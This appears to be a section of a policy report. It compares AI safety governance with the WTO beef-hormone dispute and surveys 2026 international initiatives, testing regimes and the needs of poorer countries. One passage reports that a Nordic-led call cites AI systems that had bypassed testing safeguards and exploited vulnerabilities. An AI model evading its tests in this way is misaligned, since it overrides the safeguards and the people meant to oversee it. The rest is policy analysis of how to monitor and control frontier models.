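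The judges reached no verdict on the new ban. They overturned the panel's finding against it but could not complete their own analysis, so the 1998 rulings stayed in force, according to InforMEA, a UN database of environmental law. The outcome partly reassured the EU. According to WTO (2008), the EU thought panels should not ignore genuine uncertainty when new evidence casts doubt on an earlier assessment.

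In 2009, 13 years after the first complaint, the US and the EU made a deal about trade rather than science. Europe kept its ban but let in more duty-free American beef from untreated cattle, starting at 20,000 tons a year and rising to 45,000 from the fourth year (USTR, 2009). The two sides signed a further agreement on the quota in 2019, which the EU's diplomatic service announced (EEAS, 2019). The history supports the warning in *Disciplining Health Regulations Through the World Trade Organization’s Agreement* against an overly "judicialised" use of the treaty's scientific requirements. Shared science narrowed the dispute to misuse and acceptable risk, but neither the experts nor the judges could settle how cautious Europe should be.

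### Where the analogy with AI fails

A country that bans hormone-treated beef protects its people whatever farmers do elsewhere, but banning an AI model because it is good at hacking protects them much less, since criminals abroad can still use it to attack the country. Suppose a country suffers 1,000 AI-assisted attacks a year, 100 from inside its borders and 900 from outside. If it makes developers add safeguards for users on its territory, and these stop 80% of those users' attacks, the country prevents 80 attacks a year. If every country did the same, the safeguards would prevent 800.

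Separate national rules suit some AI risks better than others. A biased hiring tool mostly harms people in the country where employers use it, so that country's law can deal with it. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, one country with a capable developer and weak rules can undo much of what the others achieve. A large market such as the EU might respond by requiring developers to apply safeguards worldwide if they want to sell there, but a small country has little leverage.

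The SPS Agreement also restrains only governments whose rules are too strict. A WTO member can have a weak food law without breaching it. This matters little for food because importing countries can reject unsafe shipments at the border, but they cannot stop an open-weight model that way. A similar agreement for AI would let the countries where developers are based challenge strict rules elsewhere, but would give other countries no way to challenge weak ones.

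Scientific evidence about AI is also harder to share than evidence about hormones. A hormone is the same molecule in every country and every year, and a laboratory can compare its residue with a Codex limit. There is no agreed equivalent for AI, and developers can replace a model before another country has finished testing it.

WTO rulings mattered because the winning country could impose sanctions. No international agreement on AI safety has anything comparable. The food precedent has also weakened, because the WTO's Appellate Body stopped hearing appeals in December 2019 after the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges.

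### What countries can share

Governments have options between a full treaty and no cooperation. The table lists forms of cooperation from least to most demanding.

| What countries share | What they have to agree on | Who has it in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Vocabulary** | What words such as "incident" mean | OECD members have a common definition of AI and a reporting form, but the UN panel wrote its own definition |
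| **Test methods** | How to produce a score | The ten members of NAAIMES, for automated tests only |
| **Incident alerts** | What to report, to whom and how fast | EU authorities among themselves. Signatories of the Paris Call have promised to share warnings |
| **Recognition of test results** | That another country's testers are good enough | No public agreement for frontier models |
| **Common triggers** | When a model deserves closer attention | The EU's members through one law. Several other jurisdictions use similar numbers without a formal agreement |
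| **Common limits** | How much risk is acceptable | The EU's members, mostly through a short list of bans |

Governments can share vocabulary, methods and alerts and still decide for themselves what to do. Recognizing another country's test results is harder because a government gives up its own check. The EU's AI Act allows this to a limited extent. Under Article 39, testing bodies in a country that has an agreement with the EU may certify high-risk systems, but this would not cover the most capable general-purpose models.

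The main benefit of recognising another country's test results is that it saves money. If five countries each require their own $2 million test of a new model, the developer pays $10 million. If four accept the fifth's result, it pays $2 million. The main danger is that they would all share any mistake in that test. If each test has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous ability, two independent tests would both miss it only 4% of the time, while one shared test would miss it 20% of the time. Real tests tend to miss some of the same things, so repeating them helps less than this, but the example still suggests that having a second institute rerun part of the full test is better than accepting the result unchecked.

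The SPS Agreement bases recognition on results. An importing country must accept a different food rule from an exporting country if the exporter proves that the rule gives the same protection. Similarly, Singapore could accept a British AI test that used different prompts from its own if Britain showed that the test was at least as likely to find the danger in the languages people in Singapore use.

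GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article, argues that common triggers are achievable. South Korea's AI law uses about 10²⁶ training operations as a reference point. The article reports that a Chinese framework has a tier for advanced systems near the same level, and that a bipartisan draft bill in the US Congress proposes a comparable threshold. It also describes a think tank's proposal for an international reference band of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations, together with capabilities well beyond the previous state of the art. The band would apply only to the risks of cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and loss of control.

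The numbers make the agreement look stronger than it is. A statute, a framework from a standards committee and a draft bill have very different legal force, and the EU's threshold is at least ten times lower than the others. A common compute threshold would also have all the weaknesses of a national one. Still, a common trigger for closer review is a much more realistic aim than a common limit, because governments can agree that a model deserves a closer look without agreeing on what to do afterwards.

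### How four governments use evidence

The EU, the United States, China and the United Kingdom could all read the same assessment, but they would use it for different purposes because their laws differ.

| | EU | United States | China | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Main basis** | A general AI law | A 2026 executive order and export controls, with separate state laws | Binding rules for public AI services and a voluntary safety framework | Existing laws for each sector, with no general AI law |
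| **Evidence that officials use** | Developers' assessments, incident reports and alerts from a scientific panel | Government tests before release | Developers' tests against official standards | Tests by UK AISI, under agreements with developers |
| **What it can lead to** | New duties, or limits on access to the market | A delayed or restricted release | Refusal to register a service | Advice, but no automatic duty |

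EU lawmakers set the risk categories first and left the Commission to adjust them as evidence arrives. When the Commission considers adding a use to the high-risk list, Article 7 of the AI Act requires it to weigh factors such as how many people the use could affect and whether it has already caused harm. Documented allegations count as evidence, so the Commission doesn't have to wait for a scientific consensus.

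The US federal government focuses on getting early access to models. President Trump's order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told agencies to design a voluntary framework in which developers would give the government up to 30 days of access before release. GCSP notes that the order centres on cybersecurity and rejects mandatory licensing. In practice, the government's approach has been less voluntary. That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI limited a release at the government's request. In October, *Lawfare* described the result as a "de facto" licensing system.

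Early access probably gives American officials better evidence about new models than any other government has. But *The Information* reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Foreign regulators can see that a model arrived late, but not what the testers found. The SPS Agreement would let a food exporter in the same position demand an explanation.

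China's *AI Safety Governance Framework* comes from TC260, a national standards committee. The second version, from September 2025, grades risk by where people use a system, how capable it is and how widely it has spread. These criteria are close to the ones Western regulators consider (area of use, tested capability and number of users), so the framework is a plausible starting point for a shared vocabulary, although it is guidance rather than law.

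China's binding rules, issued in 2023, require a security assessment for public AI services that could influence opinion. Under a 2024 TC260 document, testers draw at least 1,000 questions from a larger bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The method would be familiar to a British tester, but the first group of questions covers political content that violates "core socialist values". Passing in China would therefore mean something different from passing in Britain, even if testers in both countries followed the same procedure.

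UK AISI has tested frontier models for longer than almost any other state body and publishes some of its findings, but Britain, unlike the EU, has no law requiring developers to act on them. British tests may therefore matter most in countries that do have such laws.

### The attempts of 2026

Governments made several attempts in 2026 to go beyond separate national rules. None of them created a legal duty for any country or company.

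| Initiative | What it asks for | Link to shared evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Global Dialogue on AI Governance**, Geneva, July | Discussion among all UN members | Strong: the UN's scientific panel reports to it |
| **Call for Control of Frontier AI Models**, September | Mandatory testing and possibly an international oversight body | Partial: it cites recent failures of AI systems |
| **Paris Call**, 9 November | Tests for dangerous capabilities and shared warnings about incidents | Indirect: it would produce evidence |
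| **Bridgetown Call to Action**, 23 November | More investment in the AI capacity of poorer countries | Indirect: it would help more countries to test |
| **Guterres's framework**, proposed 23 November | Common testing, safeguards, transparency and independent oversight, within a year | Strong: comparable tests and a shared understanding of risks are part of it |
| **Manchester Compact**, proposed 30 November | Human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks | Partial: disclosure would add evidence |

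The Geneva meeting did the most to widen participation. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that 111 of the countries there had never taken part in any discussion on AI (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). He told the Security Council in November that the UN's scientific panel "gives all countries the same evidence to work from" (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

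Norway and Finland led the September call, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which refers to AI systems that had recently bypassed testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities. In *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026), Stanciuc counted 21 countries and the European Commission as supporters. By 20 November, 32 countries supported the call, according to *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (Global Issues, 2026). It was the strongest of the year's joint statements because it asked for mandatory testing.

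The Paris Call is milder, but developers signed it alongside governments. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that the signatories pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents. *The Next Web* noted that the text promises outside testing only "where appropriate" and sets no deadlines or common risk limits, and that the US, China, Google and Meta were not among the first signatories. Two weeks later, President Macron put the total at 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. He also argued that companies should have to accept the principles to enter markets (allAfrica). If a large market required this, the Call would bind companies whose home governments never signed.

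In Bridgetown, Barbados, Guterres asked governments to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). According to 谭's *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (2026), he accepted that no single model would suit every country but wanted comparable evaluations, common terms and lessons from serious accidents. This is close to the Bletchley plan, in which countries share evidence but set their own rules.

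Guterres's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said of the framework, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation". Countries could use it to build their own safety systems (Global Issues). Because the framework isn't binding, agreement is more likely, but it's unclear how the oversight could be credible if the overseers can't compel anyone to show them a model. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to carry the proposal through.

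Britain's plan has the least detail so far. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026) that Britain would seek a "Manchester Compact" during its 2027 presidency of the G20. The US and China are both G20 members, which is an advantage over the Paris Call, though either could refuse to sign. Britain is also working with smaller groups. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers AI security and international governance.

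### What coordination costs

Negotiators may take years to agree on a compute threshold that is out of date by the time they finish. The EU has struggled to update its own. A worldwide threshold would need the consent of many more governments, and if each had a veto, the least willing one would set the level.

Common rules also remove a source of evidence. The EU and California use different compute thresholds, so researchers can compare what happens to models that fall between the two. If everyone adopted the higher threshold, nobody would find out whether the lower one prevented more harm. This is a reason for countries to standardise how they record results before they standardise the rules.

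Companies can handle some differences between national rules much more cheaply than others. A developer that must report incidents within 3 days in one country and 15 days in another can meet both deadlines by reporting within 3. But if the two regulators want different facts on different forms, the developer has to do the work twice, and if one country demands logs that the other forbids it to export, it can't comply with both. Governments would save companies the most money by agreeing on forms and data transfers, and could keep their different deadlines.

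The rules for using Codex food standards suggest a compromise that would require little effort. Under the SPS Agreement, countries that don't apply an international standard as a condition for imports should explain why, and in particular whether they consider it too lax. A similar public register for AI would list each government's thresholds and its reasons for them. Readers could then tell whether two countries disagree about the evidence or about how much risk to accept.

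### Countries that cannot test

Most countries have no frontier developer and little capacity to check the models they import. According to World Bank figures cited by Gill, high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six (Global Issues). A shared alert about a dangerous AI agent is of little use to a government with nobody to act on it.

Food law has provisions for this problem. Under the SPS Agreement, rich members agree to facilitate technical assistance, poorer exporters may get more time to comply, and the least developed countries were allowed to delay most of their obligations by five years. But the duty to help is weak, because when an exporter would need substantial investment to meet an importer's rule, the importer only has to "consider" paying for assistance. Comparable proposals for AI are voluntary too. Guterres wants a global fund for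 building AI capacity (allAfrica), and participants at Bridgetown proposed regional pools of AI chips (Xinhua).

Countries can run some tests without many chips. The UN's scientific panel reported in November that models perform far worse and can be less safe in many languages, from African languages to Caribbean creoles, and it recommended that countries test in their own (allAfrica). To check whether a public model gives dangerous medical advice in Bajan Creole, which laboratories in London or San Francisco are unlikely to do, a ministry could send it 500 prompts over the internet. If two people each spent three minutes marking every answer, the marking would take 50 hours in total.

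Tests for hacking or biological weapons are far more expensive and require rare expertise, so a small country would do better to rely on tests run by others, as the hormones ruling lets countries do for food. It would then need to know how the testers reached their result and have some way to ask them questions. Kenya's limited role in the network's joint tests suggests that membership alone doesn't guarantee either.

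Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wants the conditions of sale to give small states a "kill switch" that cuts off a developer's models in an emergency. She also agreed that a frontier developer should pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados (allAfrica). A contract could provide for both without a treaty. The switch would stop a faulty model from harming its users in Barbados, but it would also cut off any hospital or bank that had come to depend on the model. It would not stop an agent attacking from a server in another country. For that, Barbados would still need help from the developer or the developer's government.
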